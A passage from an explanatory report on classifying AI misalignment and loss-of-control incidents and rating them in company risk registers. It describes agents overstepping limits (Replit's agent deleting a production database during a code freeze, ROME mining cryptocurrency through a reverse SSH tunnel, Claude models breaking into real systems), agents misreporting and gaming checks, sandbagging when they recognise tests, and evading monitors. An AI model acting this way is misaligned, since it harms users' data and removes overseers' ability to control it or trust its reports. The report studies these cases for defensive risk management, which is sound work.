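One organisation's matches can also contradict each other. In a single file, Eticas records NIST's category for harmful bias as broader than "outcome disparities" but narrower than "representational harm". If both links were right, outcome disparities would be a kind of representational harm. Eticas defines the two as separate, so at least one link is probably the wrong way round.

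The evidence on language models is no better. IBM's software uses them to suggest links, and Vejsbjerg and colleagues report positive informal feedback and more than 5,700 visits to an online demonstration. This shows interest in the tool but doesn't establish that its links are correct. Eisenberg and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to group similar risks and look for gaps or inconsistencies in their links, but they don't report how often the experts rejected its suggestions.

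A company can run its own small test by having two people separately link the ten or twenty categories that matter most to it, then comparing their answers. When they disagree, the weaker type of link is usually safer. If it turns out to be too weak, the company does an extra assessment, but a link that is too strong may leave a risk that nobody has assessed.

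## Where do the categories run into each other?

A crosswalk is useful only if people can tell which category a case belongs to, and with misalignment and loss of control they often can't. Five boundaries are especially troublesome. Each can be drawn with a sensible rule, but each rule fails in at least one realistic case.

### Did someone manipulate the agent?

A case counts as malicious manipulation if an attacker changed what the agent was trying to do, and as misalignment otherwise. This rule correctly classifies the office assistant that forwards emails because of a hidden instruction as manipulated, and the uptime agent, which nobody attacked, as misaligned.

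The categories are harder to separate when an attack starts something that the agent then continues. The security company Aikido gives the example of an agent that keeps sending out data after a single prompt injection. A filter on incoming text might have prevented all the leaks, while behavioural monitoring would be more likely to catch the later ones.

The rule also assumes that the manipulator is a person. During the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through an improvised message board. One hesitant agent went ahead after another posted "GO authorization arrived!" *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI incidents (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), treats this message as a form of peer pressure. The incident looks like manipulation if one considers only the hesitant agent, but no human directed the attack, so the group as a whole looks misaligned.

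An agent can manipulate people too. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute the same month, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. A company with a "manipulation" category should therefore specify who is manipulating whom.

### Did something simply break?

An ordinary malfunction comes from a fault that an engineer can repair, such as a software bug or a wrong setting. A misaligned AI may do something nobody wanted even when every part works as designed.

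Four incidents at Anthropic involved both. In each, a Claude model doing a hacking exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into real organisations' systems. In July 2026 Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

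By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it received. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and counts both as misalignment.

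The misconfiguration still mattered. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames operational security as well as alignment.

Few incidents get this much investigation, and without it an incident may be classified as a malfunction by default. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes labels that Simon Mylius generated automatically using MIT's categories. Of the 261 incidents in MIT's domain for safety failures, 253 are labelled "lack of capability or robustness", which leaves at most eight for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the rest of the domain combined. Perhaps misalignment has rarely caused reported harm, or perhaps news reports rarely contain the evidence needed to recognise it.

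### Did the agent have too much access?

Suppose a company could replay an incident without any of the permissions the agent didn't need. It could blame excessive permissions if the harm no longer happened, and misalignment if it still did.

This rule would put almost everything under permissions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 22 incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside their limits. In 20 of them, the agent's surroundings allowed an effect that should have been impossible. The other two were experiments designed to contain whatever the agent did. The most common weakness was an open connection out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Harm has to get past the safeguards somehow, so investigators will nearly always find access that someone should have removed.

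Bouke's model treats the agent's behaviour and its access as two factors in a multiplication:

*e = a × b*

Here *e* is the chance that the agent crosses a boundary in a given run, *a* is the chance that it tries to, and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed if it tries. Bouke cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and a colleague in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so *b* was about 50%. Halving either *a* or *b* would halve *e*, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is responsible.

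The two factors aren't fully independent, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what its surroundings make possible. They are also hard to estimate from incident reports, which usually describe successful attempts but not failed ones. A company can get better figures from its own tests by logging both blocked and successful attempts.

### Whose standard did the agent break?

Value alignment, bias and breaches of company policy seem easy to tell apart by which standard the agent broke. Breaking a company rule is a policy breach, treating groups unequally is bias, and acting against broader human values is a failure of value alignment.

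But the AI that learned to reject loan applicants from a minority group breaks all three standards with a single decision if the lender's policy bans discrimination. MIT's definitions overlap in the same way. The misalignment subdomain includes AI that acts in conflict with "ethical standards", and unfair discrimination, which belongs to another subdomain, clearly conflicts with them.

Standards can also conflict. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which a fictional company founder wanted to hide from investors a $35,000 transfer they had made. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs and warned the investors in others. Either response could be called misaligned, because helping went against the investors' interests and ordinary standards of honesty, while warning them went against the wishes of the person it was working for.

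Lemieux and Abouzeid deal with this by recording whose rule an agent broke and who is judging it, whether the user, the developer or a third party. In the loan case, the record would include the lender's policy, discrimination law and the rejected applicants. This is much more informative than "value misalignment", and it shows the lender whom it must answer to.

### Was the loss of control sudden or gradual?

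Loss of control is usually classed as sudden if it happens in an identifiable event and gradual otherwise. The two categories are hard to keep separate because gradual dependence can determine how bad a sudden failure is.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control depends on how costly recovery is, so a company's gradual dependence on an AI system could determine whether a later incident counts as loss of control. Suppose the uptime agent runs a company's servers for three years. As the administrators leave one by one, the company sees no need to replace them. One night the agent changes all the passwords and then crashes. Experienced administrators could have regained access in an afternoon, but the remaining staff need two months and several expensive consultants.

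*Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that control always belongs to someone and exists at a particular level. In this example, the IT department has lost control of the servers, but the directors may still control the company and could move its work to another supplier. The paper also discusses a classification by Bales that doesn't depend on how quickly control is lost. Bales distinguishes AI that exercises power over people, AI that undermines people's power to get what they want, and AI that plays the main role in deciding humanity's future.

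### Three causes of unclear boundaries

Some boundaries are unclear because frameworks sort by different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the key difference between incident taxonomies is whether they classify why an incident happened or what harm it did. For example, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) discusses cases in which AI invented legal advice or citations, and it has one category for the mechanism, hallucination, and another for the consequence, legal liability. Much of the overlap between misalignment and bias arises in the same way, because "bias" often refers to the unfair result and "misalignment" to what produced it. A company can solve this problem by recording the source, event and consequence separately.

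When a category depends on an AI's intent, better definitions won't help, because nobody can observe intent directly. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence about who had acted in each incident and, separately, about why. They had high confidence that an AI agent had acted in 13 of their table's 16 entries, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, an academic experiment on price-fixing.

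Everyone accepts that OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, but explanations of why they did it differ. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that agents most often joined in because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but had written that the scorer also required them to use the intended method. All three explanations draw at least partly on records of what the agents did or wrote. Anthropic's experience suggests caution about what they wrote, since the company says it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

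A company can rely less on intent by asking questions with observable answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid, for instance, record whether anyone had authorised the action, who could see it, whether a person could have overruled it at the time, and whether the agent concealed it.

Some events have several causes. Lemieux and Abouzeid use a theory of crime prevention to identify three failures in the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, OpenAI's package repository let the agents reach the internet, and Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but didn't alert the staff on call. Each failure has a different owner, so classifying the intrusion under only one would leave the other two without an owner. Aviation investigators avoid this problem with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses as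 a model. The system classifies causes at four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation, so one accident can have an entry at each level.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was "vibe coding" an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and an AI agent from the software company Replit wrote the code. On 18 July he posted on X that Replit had gone rogue and deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

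According to SaaStr's account, this happened after nine days of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. It then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that Dhaka Stream quotes that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". He also acknowledged the problem with the code freeze and said Replit had backups.

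It is less clear why the agent did it. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reports that, when Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of a motive.

The false claim about recovery may not have been a lie either. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on restoring data, so it may have made the claim up. (Lemkin could have checked, since The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore feature.) However, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent also faked data, and missing documentation is a weaker explanation for that.

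The table classifies the incident under eight frameworks. OWASP cites the incident as an example of rogue agents. The other classifications, and all the owners and safeguards, are judgements based on the frameworks' definitions and advice.

| Framework | Category | Reason | Likely owner | Safeguard it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 7.1 (misalignment) or 7.3 (lack of robustness) | The agent acted against its user's goals, or failed to work reliably | Replit's AI developers | Tests of whether the agent keeps following instructions |
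| IBM atlas | Misaligned actions | It broke explicit guidelines | Team responsible for AI policy | Tests in a wider range of situations |
| NIST generative AI profile | Confabulation, for the false claim only | It stated confidently that recovery was impossible | Replit's product team | Checking the agent's statements against documentation |
| OWASP agent list | Rogue agents | OWASP sees misalignment, concealment and self-directed action | Security team | Behavioural monitoring and a kill switch |
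| Six security agencies | Privilege risk or behaviour risk | It could change live data, and it ignored the freeze | IT operations | Separate databases and narrower access |
| Google | Rogue action | The user didn't intend the deletion | Team running the agent | Human approval before deletions |
| EU code | Loss of control if read literally, but too small to be a systemic risk | The user couldn't reliably direct the agent | Provider of the underlying model | Considering the incident in the next risk assessment |
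| California's SB 53 | Not a reportable loss of control | Nobody was hurt | None | None |

The frameworks are fairly consistent about the event, a deletion that the user had forbidden, but they differ on its cause and on whether it was serious enough to count as loss of control. Apollo Research's scheme would classify it as a deviation, the mildest degree.

Ownership is also unclear. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer of the agent, which would make Replit responsible for most of the safeguards. But the decision to put real business records in the app was SaaStr's alone.

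The category that fits the agent's behaviour best doesn't necessarily lead to the best safeguard. A company that started from "rogue agents" might buy a kill switch, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so the data could be gone before anyone reached the switch. Replit's most important change addressed excessive permissions by giving each app separate databases for development and live data, and restricting the agent to the development database by default. Bouke's review includes a database deletion from the same month, almost certainly this one, and also attributes the weakness in the agent's environment to permissions.

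Separate databases don't make an agent follow instructions, though. Replit also gave the agent access to the missing documentation, improved the restore function and added a mode for planning without changing any code. SaaStr thought these changes were useful but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze. Replit had largely solved the permissions problem but not the agent's tendency to ignore instructions, so a company that recorded only the permissions problem might have closed the case too early.

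### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The Replit and deleted firewall log cases both suggest that a company should start with the event and keep investigating the cause separately. An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba is a good test of this approach because the developers initially got the cause wrong.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was aimed at internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network.

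The violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the developers compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started the relevant actions. It had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. It had also set up a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets someone outside a network get in through a connection opened from inside. Firewalls that block only incoming connections can miss this.

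The tasks hadn't asked for any of this, and completing them didn't require it. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, but they support this explanation less well than their claim about who acted. An instrumental action helps to achieve some goal, and they don't identify a goal that mining would have served. They rule out the task prompts as the trigger but don't discuss whether a file in the training environment could have contained malicious code or instructions. If one did, the case would also involve manipulation.

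Starting with the event would have worked well here. "Unauthorised outgoing connections and use of processors" was an accurate description from the first morning, and blocking those connections would have helped whether the cause was an intruder, a bad setting or a misaligned agent. Google's "rogue action" would have fit once the logs showed that the agent was responsible, since nobody had asked for mining. "Misalignment" would have been a guess at first, and is still only the most likely explanation.

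ROME's developers, however, needed to change how the agent behaved as well as contain it, because they planned to keep training it and wanted to release it. They created tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe solutions, for later training. A company that buys a finished agent has fewer ways to fix the cause, so it can reasonably give more weight to the event.

The developers' own categories don't settle the matter. They divide security problems into three groups:

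- **Safety and security:** the agent causes harm spontaneously or gives in to a malicious input.
- **Controllability:** it oversteps the boundaries that people have set.
- **Trustworthiness:** its behaviour is hard to follow or audit, or it deceives people.

The mining fits the first two, and perhaps the third because it diverted computing power quietly. The first group also puts spontaneous harm and manipulation in the same category, so it avoids the boundary between them.

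The ROME incident also complicates classification because it happened before deployment. The AI Incident Database labels only 22 incidents as pre-deployment and 958 as post-deployment. A company that looks for misalignment only in products already in use would have missed ROME, much as release thresholds would have missed the research model that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026.

### Do people agree on how to classify incidents?

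Nobody appears to have measured whether people agree on which incidents are misalignment and which are loss of control. Several studies, most of them small, cover related questions. They often use kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

Bouke's collection is probably the most relevant, because all of its incidents concern agents that overstepped their limits. A second person classified the 22 incidents without seeing the first person's answers. They agreed fairly well on whether several agents had coordinated (a kappa of 0.74) and whether the agent had stopped safely (0.62). They agreed much less (0.33) on whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. In almost all of those disagreements, one person inferred an answer from the report and the other wrote "unknown". Both people classified incidents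 that Bouke had already selected, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed on which incidents to include.

Two experts classified ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They also sorted the incidents into MIT's 24 subdomains, which include misalignment, but ten incidents are far too few to measure agreement on any one subdomain.

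In *Unmitigated?* (2026), people used the same 24 categories to label passages from company documents rather than incidents. When two people labelled the same short passage, the average overlap between their labels was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 would mean identical labels. The categories therefore leave considerable room for disagreement.

The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more about harm than about causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) checked 150 incidents involving children and found acceptable agreement on types of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people classify five security incidents. They agreed well overall but disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less experience with that subject, so the difference may come from the people rather than the categories.

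In *Evaluation Blindness*, the author and an engineer at Meta independently gave the same labels to all 20 incidents they compared, even though some were ambiguous. For example, both labelled the cases of invented legal advice by consequence. Their agreement shows that two experts can apply a scheme consistently, but not that consequence was the right thing to record. A security team looking for the source of the error might want a label based on that instead.

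Software can classify many more incidents, but it also has trouble with unclear cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents and set aside those on which the models didn't agree. In MIT's study, some models matched the experts' agreed labels about as well as the experts had matched each other, although the experts' agreement on severity was low.

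Clearer instructions can remove some disagreements. After the second classification, Bouke tightened the rule on safe stopping. A classifier may now answer "no" only if the report states that the agent carried on, and must answer "unknown" if the report doesn't mention the subject.

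## How does such a risk get into a company's risk register?

An entry in a company's risk register can be useful before anyone has settled on its category, because people who disagree about whether an incident was misalignment may still agree on how to prevent the next one. The company mainly has to write down what might happen, who will deal with it and how much of it is tolerable.

A hypothetical web-hosting company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' servers. The agent does 2,000 tasks a month, such as freeing disk space, installing updates and restarting stopped services. One of the company's engineers has read about specification gaming and wants to add it to the risk register.

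### Start with the deployment

"Specification gaming" would be a poor entry by itself, because nobody at the company could own it or tell whether it had got better or worse since last year. The engineer has to name the agent, its job and the servers it works on.

She can't write much about the agent's goals, because the company pays a developer for access to the model and has never seen how it was trained. Even the developer may be unsure what the model learned. Stix and colleagues think researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, so they concentrate instead on three things outside the model that people can change now. The deployment context is what the AI is for and where it works. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Permissions are what it has authority to do with them.

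The engineer can use all three as fields in the register:

| Field | Questions from Stix and colleagues | Invented company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high, as in critical infrastructure? Could a failure spread to other systems? | Most customers are small shops, but one is an ambulance service. All the servers share one login system. |
| Affordances | Does the task require this tool? What else could the agent do with it? | It needs a command line on each server. It needs to see the backups, to check that they ran. It doesn't need the open internet. |
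| Permissions | What is the least authority that would be enough? What would more oversight cost? | It can delete files and change passwords without asking. It needs to do the first often and the second almost never. |

The command line is an affordance, while the authority to delete files with it is a permission. The company can't take away the command line without making the agent useless, but it can require a person to approve large deletions.

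Stix and colleagues want companies to consider every action that an affordance could enable. This is impossible for a command line, because an agent can use it to do almost anything on a server. The engineer would do better to start with outcomes that the company couldn't undo, such as losing the backups, and check whether the agent could cause them.

They also warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The company should therefore send the agent's requests for new permissions to someone who understands the risks, rather than to whoever is on duty.

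### Write the risk as source, event and consequence

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives a formula for wording entries about AI agents. Each risk should start from an element of the system, involve a way of failing and lead to at least one hazard. In one example, an agent overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. The element is the agent's ability to manage files and data, the failure is the agent's own, and the hazards are to the application and the infrastructure.

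They recognise three types of failure: agent failure, manipulation by an outsider, and a malfunction in a tool or resource. Agent failure includes misalignment, poor performance and unreliability. Grouping these together is crude by a researcher's standards but sensible for a first entry, because a company usually can't tell them apart until it has investigated.

The engineer could word her risk like this:

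- **Source:** An automatic check closes each ticket, and the agent can satisfy the check without doing the job.
- **Event:** The agent closes a ticket by a shortcut that defeats its purpose.
- **Consequence:** A customer loses files or service.

Another engineer could confirm the event from the logs and the state of the server, without having to work out what the agent was trying to do.

The engineer also worries about a worse case, in which the agent changes the passwords and staff can't stop it. None of Khoo and colleagues' nine hazard categories describes people losing the ability to stop an agent, so she has to word the risk herself and decide where it belongs in the register. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that some people treat loss of control as a harm in itself, while more see it as a dangerous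 state that may lead to harm. The second view suits a register better, because if loss of control is listed as the event, the company still records a ten-minute loss when staff regain access before any customer is harmed.

Khoo and colleagues advise companies to keep only risks that research or real cases support. This excludes purely speculative risks, but a company that waited for a real disaster before listing a risk would learn about rare ones too late. Experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown are enough to justify including this risk.

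The owner should be someone who can act on the risk. At this company that is the head of infrastructure, who can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. The engineer who noticed the problem can do neither.

### From 82 shortcuts to four

The next field is the rating, for which the engineer needs a number. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

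Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of files for building software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The hosting company's agent does similar work every day when it frees up disk space.

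Suppose this agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and staff review catches 95% of shortcuts. The second figure is invented. The number that gets past review is:

*missed shortcuts = tasks × cheating rate × (1 − share caught)*

At the rate seen in testing, 2,000 tasks a month would produce 82 shortcuts. Review would miss 5% of them, or about four a month and 49 a year.

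The choice of model makes an enormous difference to this calculation:

| Model | Cheating rate in the test | Shortcuts in 2,000 tasks | Missed if review catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 16 | About 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 82 | About 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 160 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 282 | About 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1,018 | About 51 |
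| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1,256 | About 63 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, but the differences between neighbouring models are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which would mean 24 to 156 shortcuts a month.

Switching to the model with the lowest rate could also make another risk worse. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions in tests. The engineer should check the company's entry for goal hijack before she recommends a model based on this entry.

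The result is just as sensitive to the quality of review. If staff caught 90% of shortcuts instead of 95%, they would miss twice as many, about eight a month.

Gray Swan lists this test under "Loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risk areas, but under Apollo Research's scheme a deleted file would be only a deviation. The engineer should therefore copy the number into the register but not the heading, because directors who read "loss of control: 82 cases a month" would either panic or stop trusting the register.

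### Why a test rate isn't the company's rate

The estimate of 82 would apply only if the company's work were like Gray Swan's test, and it isn't. The test result is an average over 25 scenarios, so it depends on the mix of temptations the testers chose. The hosting company may have thousands of simple restarts that offer no useful shortcut, or one kind of ticket that offers an easy one every time. Its instructions, tools and permissions also differ from those in the test.

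Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a model could look more honest in tests than it will be in use.

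Even the ranking of models can change from test to test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but on the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%.

Somebody also has to notice the cheating, which can be difficult. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for it and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST similarly presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and so builds tasks with known loopholes, where a program can detect whether an agent has used them.

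The company could use this idea to check its invented 95% by hiding known shortcuts in 40 finished tickets and counting how many its reviewers find. Finding 38 would give 95%, but with so few tickets the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Out of 82 shortcuts a month, the reviewers might then miss anywhere from one to 14. They would probably do worse with an agent that hides its shortcuts, because planted shortcuts don't come with a misleading report.

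Asking the agent about its behaviour is a poor substitute for review. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers at the AI Security Institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

Evidence from real work is scarcer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success, with possible overlap between the two. If one session is roughly one task, the hosting company would see about 40 cases of each a month at that rate. These results neither confirm nor contradict the 82, since they cover different behaviour in a different kind of work, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to tests.

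AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditors who try to make a model misbehave.

The best figure for the register would come from the company's own tickets. The engineer could pick 200 at random and check each server thoroughly. If she found six shortcuts, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%. If she found none, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 30 tickets a month. Until then, she can enter 4.1% if she marks it as coming from a test.

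### Where likelihood times impact goes wrong

Many companies rate a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. This works fairly well for the missed shortcuts. If there are 49 a year and each costs $500 to fix, the company can expect to lose about $24,500 a year and budget for it.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that the agent locks out the staff and destroys the customers' data, at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss is $25,000 a year, almost the same as from the shortcuts. But the company can pay for the shortcuts out of its maintenance budget, whereas the lockout would bankrupt it and the customers would never get their data back.

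An average is a good guide when a loss repeats many times and the company survives each one. If the loss bankrupts the company in its third year, the company does not benefit from the 1,997 later years without a loss that the average includes.

The popular method of scoring each factor from 1 to 5 can be even more misleading. The shortcuts might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which makes 10 when multiplied. The lockout would score 1 and 5, which makes 5, so the company would deal with the lockout second.

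The 1 in 2,000 figure is also a guess. The expected loss would be $250,000 a year if the true chance were 1 in 200, and $2,500 if it were 1 in 20,000. The company has no data that could distinguish between these chances.

If the company is worth only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is just $5,000 a year. The other $40 million falls on customers and insurers. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore understate a disaster most when the damage far exceeds what it can pay.

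Separate rows solve part of the problem, because the frequent shortcuts no longer hide the lockout. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents, shows how widely the damage can vary. About 41% did no real damage, 38% caused recoverable losses, 17% were costly to recover from, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. A single row rated "minor" would describe most of these incidents accurately but badly understate the last group.

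The company should not apply the 3.4% to its 49 missed shortcuts and predict one or two disasters a year. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model assigned the severity ratings, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a minor shortcut in a bug fix.

For the severe row, the company should drop the multiplication and set a limit. It names the outcomes it won't accept and blocks every credible route to them, however unlikely. The limit covers only credible routes because someone can invent a story in which almost any software destroys the company. The affordances and permissions fields help to decide which routes are credible. An agent that can only read the backups has no direct route to deleting them, but it gains one if somebody has left the backup system's password in a file on a server.

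### Better ways to rate the risk

One problem with ordinary ratings is that they depend on personal judgement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how optimism, a colleague's early guess or a memorable recent incident can distort a score. Teams also have a reason to keep scores low, since a high one may delay their project.

Murphy and Matthews replace the two overall guesses with 64 observable factors. The likelihood factors include how often security incidents happen and how complex the model is. The impact factors include how much the system does without a person and how hard the harm is to repair. The hosting company would ask how many tickets the agent closes without review, whether anyone has tested it on this work, and how many customers share a server, instead of asking how likely the agent is to cheat.

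This is an improvement, mainly because someone else can check the answers. It doesn't fully solve the problem of rare disasters, because an incident count is zero until the first incident. Murphy and Matthews also add the factors up, so an agent with nine reassuring answers and one alarming one, such as being able to delete every backup, can still get a low total. The company should treat an answer like that as a reason to stop, whatever the total.

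System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard-finding method that the six security agencies recommend, does without a score. Barrett and colleagues apply it to loss of control because older methods work best when a system's behaviour is mostly predictable and its objectives stay fixed. STPA has four steps, which the engineer could apply to the lockout:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is the permanent destruction of customers' data. The hazard is that the agent can change the servers while nobody can revoke its access.
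2. **Draw the control structure.** The staff on call give orders, the login system carries them out, the agent is what they are trying to control, and the logs tell them what it is doing.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** Staff might fail to revoke access, revoke it too late, or revoke it while the agent is halfway through moving a customer's files.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The logs might arrive ten minutes late. Each person on call might assume that the other has dealt with it. The agent might have changed the passwords that staff need to revoke its access.

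The last of these discoveries is the most valuable. The login system works as designed and the agent has permission to change passwords, but this combination lets the agent lock out the people who are supposed to stop it. The company can fix this by giving staff a separate emergency login that the agent can't reach.

Barrett and colleagues analyse only a simple control structure in normal operation. They don't address alignment, systems with several agents, AI that improves itself or cases where nobody in particular is in charge. STPA can show how an agent's bad behaviour would get past the staff, but not how often the agent will behave badly.

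Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to measure the agent's side. They give a model three scores and multiply them together:

*loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion*

They divide motive, capability and evasion into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 sets of tests. Motive covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. Capability covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge of weapons. Evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage. The tests measure behaviour, despite the psychological names.

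Multiplying the three factors makes sense because a model needs all of them to cause harm deliberately. A capable model that never tries to do harm scores low, as does one that tries but is always caught.

To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues put 13 models through 400 simulated cases. The cases covered four areas: models changing themselves beyond authorised limits, undermining rival agents, pursuing hidden objectives, and working together to get round restrictions. Each area had five scenarios of 20 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and GPT-4.1, an older model, failed to notice when it reviewed the record.

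The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of models and scenarios, it was 0.57. Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to monitoring evasion. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the versions that reasoned before answering were more capable but scored worse on motive.

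The correlation of 0.84 is high, but it comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Five of the models are from the Qwen family, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three factors, so the test uses the same categories as the score, and a different set of scenarios might not give as high a correlation. The weaker figure of 0.57 is more relevant to a company with one particular use in mind, and it leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

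The hosting company can't sensibly run 29 sets of tests, some of them about weapons. It also needs to know what this agent can reach on these servers, which the score leaves out. The three factors are still a useful check on the severe row. The company can do little about the motive or capability of a model it buys, so most of its effort should go into monitoring and access. The score is a poor guide to accidental loss of control, because agents can cause chaos without any motive.

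### Safeguards for the company and for the developer

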